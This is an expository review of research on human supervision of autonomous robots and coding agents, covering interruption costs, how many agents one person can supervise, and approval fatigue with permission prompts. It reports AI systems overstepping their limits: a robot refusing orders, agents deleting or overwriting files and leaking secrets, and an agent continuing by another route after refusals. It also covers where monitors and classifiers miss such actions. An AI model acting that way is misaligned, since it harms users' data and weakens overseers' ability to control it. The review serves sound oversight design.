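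On average, students completed 2.6 of their three transmissions with the autonomous robot and only 0.8 with the obedient one. They also gave about a third fewer commands, 54.4 against 79.9. They measured the same number of rocks with either robot, 6.4 on average. They got slightly more of the multiplications right with the autonomous robot (4.5 against 3.5), but the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.08).

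The robot called out the remaining time every 30 seconds, but students who had to order the transmission themselves still usually failed to do it. More reminders would probably not have helped much, because the students were busy with arithmetic. Having the robot transmit on its own when they forgot did help.

The students did not seem to mind being overruled. The autonomous robot refused orders from nine of the ten, yet they rated it no more disobedient than the robot that always obeyed. On a nine-point scale, they gave it 7.0 for acting like a member of the team, compared with 3.5 for the obedient robot.

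But the autonomous robot also communicated differently. It announced when it was changing goals, for example by telling the student that time was running out and it needed to find a place to transmit. When it refused an order, it explained why. Autonomy and communication improved together, so the experiment does not show how students would have reacted to a robot that silently drove away. The Blocks World agent was much closer to such a robot.

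The robot's task was also easier to separate from the student's, because the robot could look for a signal without interrupting the student's multiplication. In Blocks World, both players needed the same blocks and used the same doors, so the agent's choices constantly affected what the student should do next. This may explain much of the difference between the results.

### Letting the situation decide

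An agent can have more autonomy at some times than at others. In *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace* (2024), 50 people worked with a simulated robot in an office to sort books, file documents in labelled folders and answer the door for new deliveries. Only the person could pick up documents and only the robot could pick up labels, so each needed the other.

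Ten people worked with each of five versions of the robot. The version with no autonomy waited for commands. With low autonomy, it asked what to do when it saw a reason to change task, and with moderate autonomy, it suggested an action and waited for approval. With high autonomy, it acted and informed the person, but it still had to ask for any change in what the person was doing. The adaptive version moved between these levels. When it was confident which colour of label the person needed, it brought the label; otherwise, it asked.

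The researchers counted commands and the robot's messages over three eight-minute trials per person. The table gives averages per trial. The message figures and the totals are calculated from those counts.

| Robot's autonomy | Commands from the person | Messages from the robot | Messages the person acted on | Commands plus messages acted on | Team score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 206.0 |
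| Low | 31 | 73 | 20 | 51 | 197.4 |
| Moderate | 19 | 38 | 25 | 44 | 203.3 |
| High | 16 | 5 | 1 | 17 | 210.9 |
| Adaptive | 17.5 | 21 | 9 | 26 | 220.0 |

(The paper prints lower totals for every version that sent messages. They closely match the average of the two counts, not their sum.)

Interaction rose and then fell as autonomy increased. The robot that asked what to do had far more exchanges with people than the robot that waited, because people gave it just as many commands and also answered some of its questions. Exchanges became rare only when the robot could act without an answer.

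The low-autonomy robot sent a message about every seven seconds, and people reacted to 27% of them. Several participants said they missed messages because they were concentrating on their own work. The messages appeared as text on the screen, and people had to move a hand from the keyboard to the mouse to answer, so a better interface might have helped. Still, this robot communicated the most, and its teams had the lowest average score.

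Teams with the adaptive robot had the best average score, and the researchers conclude that they performed best, but the differences in score were not statistically significant. Teams with the adaptive and high-autonomy robots did accept significantly more deliveries than the others. People could not see behind them and often missed the doorbell, so a robot that could answer the door without permission helped. The planetary robot helped in much the same way when it transmitted after the students forgot.

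The high-autonomy robot sometimes brought a label of the wrong colour, and participants usually coped by filing a different document or ordering another label. One participant wanted to know in advance which label was coming, so they could choose a matching document. A short notice from the robot would be enough, without any decision from the person. Others disliked being told to change their plans, particularly when they were already about to do what the robot suggested. Participants answered only 22 of the 140 messages the high-autonomy robot sent.

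### When the automation breaks down

The Blocks World agent never failed, and the office robot's mistakes wasted only seconds. Opacity should matter more when automation fails and a person has to take over. In 2014, human factors researchers published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

They counted a system as more automated if it did more of a given stage of the work or took on later stages. In a hospital, for example, a machine might flag abnormal symptoms, then combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, and deliver the drug through a pump.

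Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, so the researchers compared rankings, using a correlation that runs from −1 (exactly reversed) to +1 (identical). While the automation worked, more automation went with better performance (+0.51, from 16 experiments). When it broke down and people had to do the task by hand, more automation beforehand went with worse performance (−0.34, from nine experiments). People also tended to be less aware of the situation when more was automated (−0.29, from eleven experiments). The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees have further to fall.

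The trade-off looked much steeper in six experiments where automation went from helping people understand a situation to choosing what to do about it, with a correlation of −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. The researchers suggest that people stay more aware if they choose the actions themselves. This fits the Blocks World errors, which increased once the agent chose its own colours. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both were by members of the meta-analysis team, so the correlation is a weak basis for a design rule, though it is a reason to run more experiments.

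The meta-analysis supports the view that more automation can leave people worse prepared. The researchers also checked whether clearer displays of the automation's state made this trade-off milder. They found no such relationship, but they had too few experiments to rule one out.

Researchers disagree about how far results like these apply outside the laboratory. David Kaber, who ran several of the 18 experiments, had raised concerns about inconsistent patterns in individual studies of automation levels. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that they doubt anyone can use such data to predict performance in a reasonably complex system. They agree with the sociologist Charles Perrow that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable. They would rather derive design principles from observing complex work.

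The objection has some force here, since all but four of the experiments used students, and only three used experts in realistic simulations. The meta-analysis found no sign that expertise changed the trade-off, but three experiments could easily miss such an effect. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the trade-off model and argues that simpler and more elaborate versions of it can answer some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. This supports the model's usefulness to designers but doesn't settle whether the correlations hold in a working control room.

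The 18 experiments also give a less clear result on workload than the Blocks World rankings do. Twelve of them measured how hard people said they had worked. In six, people with more automation reported less work, in four there was no relationship, and in two people with more automation tended to report working harder. The overall correlation was weak (−0.24) and just missed significance.

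## How much human time do interruptions and supervised agents take?

Workload ratings can't be converted into minutes, so they don't show how much of a working day an agent takes up. Suppose the programmer with the billing service writes a new feature while her coding agent upgrades the date library. Each time the agent asks her something, she loses time answering and then finding her place in the feature again. She may also make mistakes when she resumes, or finish the day more tired. Researchers have measured these effects for decades, though mostly with email, phone calls and news alerts rather than agents.

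### From a few seconds to half an hour

Even a very short interruption takes up more time than it lasts. Helen Hodgetts and Dylan Jones of Cardiff University gave people a simple seven-step task on a computer. According to Medical Xpress' *Now where was I again?* (2009), an interruption of only five seconds slowed people down on the next step, because they had to work out where they were in the task and what they had planned to do.

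Iqbal and Bailey (2005), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments*, timed this delay, which they call resumption lag. Twelve people planned routes, edited documents and sorted emails. An experimenter watched their screens and sent each of them a news article, which they had to read and choose a title for. After closing the article, they took an average of two to seven seconds, depending on when it had arrived, to resume useful work on the original task.

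The delays were far longer in an office. Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, logged the computer use of 27 people at Microsoft for two weeks. People who switched to their email after an alert took nine and a half minutes on average to return to any of the programs they had left, and then about another sixteen minutes to get properly back to what they had been doing. After instant messages, the delays were about eight minutes and then eleven or twelve. After 27% of the interruptions, people took more than two hours to resume the task.

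Iqbal and Bailey had told people in the laboratory to go straight back to work, but the office workers read other messages and visited other programs first. The alert may have prompted them to leave their work, but it was not the only reason they stayed away so long, and they said that they habitually checked their email without any alert. A few very long absences also raised the averages. Multiplying these figures by the number of times an agent asks for something would therefore be a mistake. At 26 minutes each, forty permission prompts would take the programmer more than seventeen hours, which is far too high an estimate if she answers most of them in a row.

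In the office study, people returned sooner to windows that were still mostly visible than to windows that other programs had covered. This suggests that a programmer would get back to work sooner after a question in the editor she is already using than after the same question in a chat program, where she also has messages from colleagues.

### Working faster under interruption

Interruptions do not always slow people down. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) asked 48 people, mostly German university students, to play a human resources manager and answer twelve emails in each of three rounds. During two of the rounds, a "supervisor" contacted them about every two minutes by phone or instant message. The supervisor's questions were about human resources in one round and unrelated things in the other, such as how many hot dogs to buy for the company party.

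Excluding the time people spent on the supervisor's questions, the work took 22.8 minutes without interruptions, 20.3 minutes with related questions and 20.6 minutes with unrelated ones. People who were interrupted made no more errors and were just as polite, but they tended to write slightly shorter emails.

Interrupted people worked faster, but their average stress rose from 6.9 to more than 9 on a 20-point scale, and their frustration rose from 4.7 to about 6.5. They also reported more effort and time pressure. They gave all these ratings after only about twenty minutes of interrupted work. Mark and colleagues suggest that people hurry to make up for the time they expect to lose, but could not say whether people would get used to interruptions over a longer period or whether the strain would build up.

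The interruptions themselves still take up part of the workday. Office workers in an earlier field study had described interruptions about their current task as helpful, but in the experiment, related questions were no less disruptive than the ones about hot dogs. So the programmer should not assume that her agent's questions won't disrupt her work just because they concern the same billing service.

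Evidence on whether interruptions cause errors is mixed. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, a review of military supervision by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, cites research in which interruptions under time pressure slowed people's thinking and caused mistakes in their main task. It also cites an experiment in which people lost time and accuracy merely by reconsidering whether to switch tasks. Interruptions probably do less harm to someone writing a routine email than to someone halfway through writing a function, because a short email can be reread in a few seconds.

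### Waiting for a natural break

Iqbal and Bailey's resumption times varied widely because the interruptions came at different points in the task. In earlier experiments, they had measured people's pupils, which widen with mental effort, to find the points in each task that took the least and most effort. In document editing, the best time to interrupt was after the last edit, before the person went to save the file, and the worst was when the person had placed the cursor and was about to type.

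People took 2.1 seconds to resume their work after an interruption at the best moment, 6.7 seconds at the worst and 5.7 seconds at a random one. Good and bad moments were often only a few seconds apart, so a system would only need to hold a message briefly to make it less disruptive. People also found the well-timed interruptions less annoying, but these differences fell just short of statistical significance.

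The same two researchers later built software to detect such moments automatically. In *Oasis* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2010), sixteen students spent about two hours programming or drawing diagrams, and each received sixteen notifications. The software delivered some immediately and held others until it detected the end of a step. Holding them reduced frustration by 20% and reaction time by 25%. The average delay was about 90 seconds.

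The software often missed the breaks, detecting only 59% of them in programming and 52% in diagram work, even when it no longer had to tell large breaks from small ones. Users wanted messages relevant to their task while they were still working on it, because otherwise they felt they had to go back. General announcements could wait until the task was finished. A coding agent could likewise wait until the programmer finishes her current edit to ask about the file she is editing, and leave a question about another project until she stops for coffee.

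The person can also choose when to handle an interruption. Cummings and colleagues describe research by Daniel McFarlane in which people performed better if they could negotiate when an interruption began. When they had to deal with it immediately, they were prompt but made more mistakes.

### Assistants that interrupt programmers

*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) studied the timing of messages from a programming assistant built on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. Eighteen computer science students used three versions to write small Python programs, such as an event scheduler. The first version replied only when a student asked. The second also offered help or changed the code without being asked, for instance when the student finished a block of code, ran the program, pasted in several lines or did nothing for 30 seconds. The third did the same, but also showed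 its own cursor and a short note about what it was doing, and let students attach conversations to particular lines of code.

| Average result | Replies only when asked | Also interrupts | Interrupts and shows its activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds to take in each response | 34.5 | 19.8 | 18.7 |
| Disruption, from 1 to 7 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Awareness of the assistant's actions, from 1 to 7 | 6.6 | 4.2 | 5.4 |

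Students understood each response faster when the assistant took the initiative, perhaps because the help arrived when it was relevant. But they did not finish their tasks any sooner, taking just under seventeen minutes on average, with no significant difference among the versions. They also found both interrupting versions much more disruptive than the one that waited. The visible cursor and notes seemed to help, but the differences between the two interrupting versions were too small to confirm in this experiment.

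The assistant took the initiative 398 times. Students used 53% of these interventions and ignored or missed 35%, while the remaining 12% interrupted their work without helping. Interventions worked best after a student had pasted several lines or run the program, when students used roughly 70% of them. Students ignored about half of the messages sent after they finished a block of code, although this seemed an equally natural break. Many of these messages had little content, only acknowledging the finished code and asking whether the student wanted more help.

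Inactivity was a poor sign that a student could be interrupted. Pu and colleagues had hoped that students who stopped typing had little on their minds, but students said they were usually thinking hard. Most welcomed help with debugging. Only four disruptions occurred during debugging, though it accounted for a quarter of all exchanges, compared with eighteen while students were writing new code.

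The participants were students doing short tasks, and the assistant worked in the same file at the same time, so its edits could collide with theirs. An agent that upgrades a library in a separate copy of the code doesn't cause this kind of disruption, but it can still ask questions at bad moments.

### How many agents can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers accept that every robot needs some attention and ask how many robots one person can manage. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) describes a trend towards using the time that autonomy frees to manage several robots at once. How many a person can manage depends on each robot's neglect time (NT), which is how long it performs acceptably on its own, and its interaction time (IT), which is how long a person must then attend to it to bring it back to full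 performance.

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, use neglect time as their measure of autonomy and define a robot's attention demand, which is how much of the user's attention it takes. If an agent alternates between working alone and receiving attention, its demand is the share of each cycle that the person spends on it:

attention demand = IT / (IT + NT)

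The number of agents that would fill all of the person's time is one divided by this share:

agents per person = (IT + NT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood call this number the fan-out. The "+ 1" is the agent the person is attending to, and NT / IT is the number of other agents that can run in the meantime.

How much human time an agent needs depends on both how long it works alone and how much attention it needs afterward. If each agent works alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention, a programmer can supervise 9 / 1 + 1 = 10 agents, because by the time she has spent a minute on each of the other nine, the first one needs her again. If each agent works alone for 45 minutes and then needs 5 minutes, she can still supervise only 45 / 5 + 1 = 10. The agents run five times as long but need five times as much attention after each run, so the longer runs save her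 no time.

This conclusion changes if the programmer has work of her own. Suppose she supervises only one agent for eight hours and needs two minutes to get back into her own feature after each visit. The nine-minute agent needs 48 visits a day, and the 45-minute agent needs about ten. Both take 48 minutes of direct attention, but she spends another 96 minutes getting back into her work with the first and only about 20 with the second. The two minutes are an assumption, and the laboratory and office studies would support anything from a few seconds to much longer. But any fixed delay after each visit favours the agent with longer runs.

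### What the formula leaves out

The basic formula assumes that a person turns to an agent the moment it needs her. In practice she may not notice that it has stopped, or she may need time to understand the situation before she can help. A rough correction, which researchers have used for people who supervise several unmanned aircraft, adds waiting time (WT) to the denominator:

agents per person = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

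Adding 4 minutes of waiting lowers the result for the 45-minute agent from 10 to 45 / (5 + 4) + 1 = 6, and for the nine-minute agent from 10 to 9 / (1 + 4) + 1 = 2.8. The correction makes most sense when no agent benefits from the person's attention during the wait, for instance because she has not seen the request. If she spends the four minutes helping another agent, the first one loses time but her attention is not wasted.

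The formula also assumes that the agents are alike, that their tasks are separate, that they need help one at a time and at regular intervals, and that a person can switch among them all day without effort or fatigue. When several need help at once, they have to queue. Cummings and colleagues report a simulation in which operators supervising missiles performed significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, at both a slow and a fast pace. The operators planned and supervised but did not steer anything by hand. Studies of air traffic control found a similar decline beyond 16 aircraft. These limits are specific to those tasks, so 16 is not a target for coding agents, but they show that a person can reach capacity even when each machine needs only high-level instructions.

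The formula fits language-model agents even less well because their interaction time depends on what they have done. A robot that has driven twice as far down a corridor may need the same instruction at the end, but a coding agent that has worked for 45 minutes may have changed thirty files. Before the programmer can give a useful answer, she has to remember what she asked for, read the changes and understand the reasons for them. If rebuilding this context adds four minutes to a five-minute review, she can supervise six agents instead of ten, the same reduction as from four minutes of waiting. If the context gets harder to rebuild the longer she stays away, interaction time may grow faster than neglect time, and longer runs will then take more of her attention overall.

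Neglect time is also hard to observe. Suppose the agent guesses the time zone wrong after two minutes, then works for another 43 minutes without stopping. Its performance became unacceptable at minute two, but the programmer sees a 45-minute run and could easily enter 45 in the formula. She would learn the right number only if she reviewed the work or a customer reported the error.

When two agents work on the same code, the second can also add to the interaction time of the first. If one upgrades the date library while the other rewrites the invoice module, the programmer has to reconcile their changes. She can shorten her interaction time by reading less carefully, as people may do when they face many requests. The formula would then give a higher number of agents, even though she was supervising them less well.

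### The time an agent spends waiting

Unanswered requests also delay the work. An agent that stops for permission does nothing until somebody responds, so anyone who needs the finished work has to wait too.

Iqbal and Horvitz's office study gives a rough idea of how long an agent might wait for an answer. People switched to their email within 15 seconds after 41% of alerts. After the rest, they took about seven and a half minutes on average, and the average for all alerts was about five minutes. People may treat an agent's prompts differently from email, but if each of the forty prompts in the library upgrade waited five minutes, the agent would wait three hours and twenty minutes for answers that took the person less than seven minutes in total. An agent that asked only about its plan would wait five minutes.

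She could prevent most of this delay by watching the agent and answering at once, but then she would get little of her own feature written. Waiting for a good moment to ask also adds delay. The 90-second delay in *Oasis* is trivial for one question, but forty such delays add up to an hour if they come one after another. An agent can reduce the loss by asking related questions together, or by continuing with parts of the job that do not depend on the answer. However, a list of questions takes longer to answer, and the answer may require changes to work the agent has done in the meantime.

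Another way to avoid the wait is to let a machine act unless a person objects in time. The Patriot missile system has a mode that gives operators about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision to fire. In March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in friendly airspace, and ten days later another shot down an American F/A-18 returning to base. Cummings and colleagues judge that 15 seconds was too short for operators to rule out false targets and establish whether an aircraft was friendly. Far less is at stake in the billing upgrade, but if the agent allowed only 15 seconds for objections before carrying on, the programmer at lunch would have no real chance to object.

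## Do people still check when an agent asks for approval often?

A permission prompt protects the billing service only if the programmer reads it. Even at her desk, she may approve forty requests without reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, presents auto mode as a way to deal with this approval fatigue.

### How approving becomes a habit

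Nearly all of the agent's requests during the library upgrade are harmless, such as running the tests, editing a file or installing a package. When the programmer approves a request, the work continues at once, whether or not she has read it. If she refuses, the agent stops or tries another route, and she may have to explain what she wanted instead. Approving without reading rarely causes a visible problem. After enough repetitions, she responds as soon as a prompt appears and hardly takes in its contents.

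People who read every approval request carefully find few dangerous ones. If one request in a thousand is dangerous and each takes ten seconds to read, a reviewer would spend nearly three hours reading for every dangerous request found. These numbers are only illustrative, but the time grows as the agent improves, because bad requests become rarer. A more self-sufficient agent therefore gives people less reason to read its requests and less practice at recognising bad ones.

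Inattention to frequent prompts is older than coding agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises research in which people paid less attention to security warnings after seeing them repeatedly. Studies of Android phones also found that users paid limited attention to permission requests and had limited understanding of them.

Salerno and colleagues also interviewed 18 software practitioners about agents. One worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike: "So after that, I stopped caring." Another thought having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

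A similar change may happen when people review an agent's finished code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared each reviewer's early and late decisions on agents' pull requests, which are sets of proposed changes that a project's reviewers accept or reject. Approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while the number of comments on particular lines of code fell by 22%. Over the same period, approval of pull requests written by people fell. The agents' pull requests had not become smaller, and the rise in approval remained after the researchers controlled for calendar time.

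Yu and colleagues think that habit under a growing workload fits the whole pattern better than reviewers having learned which agents to trust, partly because reviews also took longer to arrive. The reviewers still rejected most of what agents sent them. The habit may well be stronger with permission prompts, because a prompt interrupts other work, while reviewing a pull request is a separate task.

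### Consenting to more than one expected

People can also miss a bad proposal when they have seen only a few. Under management by consent, automation proposes goals and actions, and the operator decides whether to allow them. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents while air traffic control sent them instructions. Every descent contained a conflict, either between goals within an instruction or between a sound instruction and the way the automation carried it out.

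The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially when short of time, and so let the automation go ahead. They did particularly badly when the fault lay in how the automation carried out the instruction, and worst when it did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute this to poor feedback from the automation and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do.

The reason seems to be that people look for what they expect to see. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (2000), Olson gives the example of a pilot who switches to a parallel runway. The flight computer accepts the new runway but deletes the altitude limits the pilot had entered for the descent, because it cannot determine whether they still apply. Air traffic control still expects the aircraft to stay within them. Pilots tend to check that the runway has changed, but often don't check whether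 anything was deleted. In one simulator study, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the necessary information still failed to notice the error among its many similar numbers.

The programmer could make the same mistake on her third prompt of the day. She expects a command that installs the new date library, so she reads the request only to check for the library's name, finds it and approves the command. She misses that the command also upgrades two other packages that the billing service uses.

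### One dangerous command in a coding session

The largest direct test of permission prompts comes from Anthropic, which sells a coding agent. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about their approvals. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it.

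Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The classifier that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic also counted how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, and the rest of the table is calculated from those counts.

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

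The testers would have added almost nothing as a second check after the classifier. The classifier let 116 commands through, and the testers refused only six of them, so using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

Testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, about 17% of those that appeared early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce this drop, but Anthropic doesn't give the counts behind either figure or explain why some testers saw more prompts than others. If testers who clicked through quickly saw more prompts, they would make up more of the testers who reached 50, and that would account for some of the drop.

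Testers who had seen few prompts still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue within the session cannot explain most of the failures. Some testers may have brought a habit of approving without checking from their ordinary work. Others may not have understood the command, or may not have cared what happened to a project that wasn't theirs.

That last possibility is the main reason for caution. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and approving a destructive command in a throwaway environment is a much smaller mistake than doing so on a live billing service. On the other hand, they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, and the commands were meant to be obviously dangerous. The net effect of these influences is unclear. The result is good evidence that many people approve prompts without weighing them, but weaker evidence that programmers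 catch only one dangerous command in seven on their own projects.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the comparison, since it was announcing that auto mode would become the default for many of its customers. In March, however, it had reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped what an employee wanted. It also wrote then that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anybody who carefully approves every action by hand. That is consistent with the August experiment, which suggests that few people approve actions that carefully.

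Evidence from real projects points in the same direction. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own settings, and Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, so the manual sessions may have included more work in which serious harm was possible.

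### Why a high approval rate proves little

Anthropic reported in March that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August that they approved 97%. The company thinks a rate this high suggests many users approve by reflex, although it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

The second point undermines the first. A careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. Let d be the share of requests that are dangerous, c the share of dangerous requests that a person refuses, and f the share of harmless requests that the person refuses anyway, perhaps because they are unnecessary. Then

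approval rate = 1 − [d × c + (1 − d) × f]

Two programmers can have the same approval rate even if only one of them reads the requests. Suppose one request in a hundred is dangerous. A programmer who refuses every dangerous request and 2% of the harmless ones refuses about 3% of all requests (1% + 1.98%), so she approves about 97%. A colleague who reads nothing and refuses 3% of requests at random also approves 97%, but he catches only 3% of the dangerous ones.

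To tell whether people are really checking, somebody has to know which requests were bad, so the experiment with planted commands is more informative than millions of ordinary approvals, despite its artificial setting. Anthropic also contrasts the 3% of permission requests that users refuse with the 39% of plans they reject, but a plan contains many more choices to disagree with than a request to run the tests.

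The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% between March and August is also hard to interpret. Users may have become less attentive, the agent may have made fewer requests that deserved a refusal, or the mix of users may have changed. The rate covers only the prompts that people still see, and a growing number of users have arranged to see fewer.

### Getting rid of the prompts

Suppose the programmer has approved the test command fifteen times. The tests run in Python, so she writes an allow-rule that lets Claude Code run, without asking, any command that starts Python. The prompts about the tests stop, but the agent can now also run any Python program it writes without asking, including one that deletes the folder of old invoices.

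Rules like hers are common. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands, and that this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. It also reports that 5% allow any shell command outright and another 43% have rules for whole interpreters such as Python, which in practice permit nearly as much. It is unclear from the post whether these two figures are percentages of all users or only of those who had written a rule. At some point, 62% of users had either switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

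These records show what people did, so they don't have the weaknesses of a survey or a staged task, but they don't show how many people were being reckless. Someone who runs an agent in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and networks its commands can reach, may have good reason to switch off the prompts. Anthropic does not report how many of the sessions without checks ran in a sandbox. Salerno and colleagues surveyed 115 practitioners after the interviews, and 82.2% of those who answered the permission questions said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment.

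For anyone without such protection, too many prompts can result in less oversight than a few would, because people may switch them off. A programmer who clicks through forty requests might still stop at one that mentions the invoice database, but she can't do that once she has switched the requests off.

### When reading the prompt would not have helped

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. ("YOLO mode" is a nickname for letting an agent act without asking.) The reports involve 13 products. Confirmed harm is described in 158 reports, 49 demonstrate a possible attack, and 83 describe a weakness that had not yet led to either. Agents overwrote files, deleted them or leaked secrets such as passwords. Among the cases of harm or attack where the outcome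 was known, 40% involved something that nobody could recover.

The researchers sorted the causes by whether they lay with the language model, with the software around it or with the user's review, and a report could have several. User review contributed to 105 of the 290. In 80 of these, the action had gone through on automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, somebody did get a prompt, but it was uninformative. (The two counts overlap.)

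Uninformative prompts are a separate problem from fatigue. A request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script. Zhong and colleagues describe a project that depends on a malicious package. When the agent gets approval to build the project, the package secretly reads the user's private login key. Even an alert programmer would have approved the build, because the prompt shows the command but not what it will do to her files.

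Long commands are also hard to check. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, once asked permission to replace a single word in a file. The prompt showed a chain of shell commands that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word and searched for the result. It also included an option to stop being asked about the editing tool. A programmer would have to read through the commands to work out whether only one file would change.

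People may also turn off protection that gets in the way. One user of Cursor, another coding product, turned off its protection against deletion so the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

These reports cannot show how often prompts fail, because people publish disasters and rarely write about the times they read a prompt and said no. The exact counts also depend partly on judgement, since the researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its labels. The model was a cause in 168 reports and the surrounding software in 218, each more often than the user's review was, so it would be unfair to blame the failures mainly on careless users.

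### What developers say about their own checking

Salerno and colleagues found that people vary in how carefully they check permission requests. In their survey, 47.7% of respondents said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee who read and decided on each request called it exhausting.

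People also read selectively. Of the respondents, 76.6% said they paid more attention to requests to write or delete something or to gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. If they do this reliably, skimming the rest is a sensible way to use limited attention. It works less well for the setup script or the poisoned build, which look neither risky nor unexpected. Time pressure can also stop people from reading even the risky requests. One interviewee said that with three hours left before a deadline, he would read nothing, test the result and ship it if it worked.

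In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review. Of these developers, 64% often did so for at least one type. By type, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for reaching the internet or outside services.

Among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved some type of action without close review. The figure for other developers was 67%, and the difference could easily be chance. Reviewing the code can't fully make up for careless approvals, because some actions never appear in the code. If the agent reads a password file during the upgrade, even a perfect review of the new billing code will not reveal it.

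Developers who knew about the risks did not check more closely either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and face more prompts. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they did not add safeguards to compensate.

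Both surveys rely on volunteers describing their own habits, and people probably overstate how much they read. Neither survey can show that any particular approval was a mistake. But they give a reason to be careful with agents that learn from past approvals. Salerno and colleagues warn that someone may have approved the same request many times because they were tired or had a deadline, not because they want the agent to stop asking.

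Refusals can be ambiguous too. One interviewee turned down several of Codex's requests while debugging. The agent stopped asking and carried on, apparently in another way, and he could not tell whether it was still staying within the limit he had tried to set. Someone who refuses a request to open the password file may mean only that the agent should not open that file, or that it should not get the password at all, and a prompt with two buttons doesn't let them say which.

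### People who did refuse

People do not always approve everything when an agent asks often. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were needed for the user's request. The other seven went beyond it, such as reading recent bank transactions or announcing publicly that the user was away.

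One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. On average, they blocked 59.6% of the seven unwanted actions and approved 94.1% of the necessary ones. Most of the unwanted actions they approved look mild. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight. Nobody had asked for this call, but many travellers might welcome it. Excluding that call, they blocked about two thirds of the unwanted actions. They spent around eight seconds on each decision.

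Several differences between the two studies could explain why these people did far better than Anthropic's testers. More than a third of the assistant's actions were out of bounds, so participants soon had a reason to keep checking, whereas each tester saw one planted command among otherwise ordinary prompts. The assistant also described its actions in everyday language, including details such as the amount of money or the recipient, while the testers had to interpret commands. The whole study took about eleven minutes. Yan's experiment does not show which of these differences mattered, and reading somebody's bank records is a different kind of danger from running a destructive command.

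Fewer prompts may not make people more careful. A second group of 35 people first wrote standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions later. They saw about 11 prompts each, compared with 18 in the group that had to decide on everything. But they approved 66.8% of the unwanted actions that reached them, compared with 40.3% in the other group.

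Perhaps writing a rule made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. Yan treats this comparison as exploratory, because people with rules saw an unwanted action only if their own rule sent it to them. In a third group, a model approved eight of the safe actions and sent people the other ten actions. This group also did not refuse more than the people who saw everything. But no participant saw more than 18 prompts, far fewer than the 50 after which Anthropic's testers did worst.

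## How does supervision change as people gain experience and agents run for longer?

A programmer who has stopped approving every command may still supervise the agent. She might keep it running in a window beside her own work and interrupt it when she sees it editing the wrong module. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looks for this kind of supervision in records of how people use Claude Code.

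### More freedom and more interruptions

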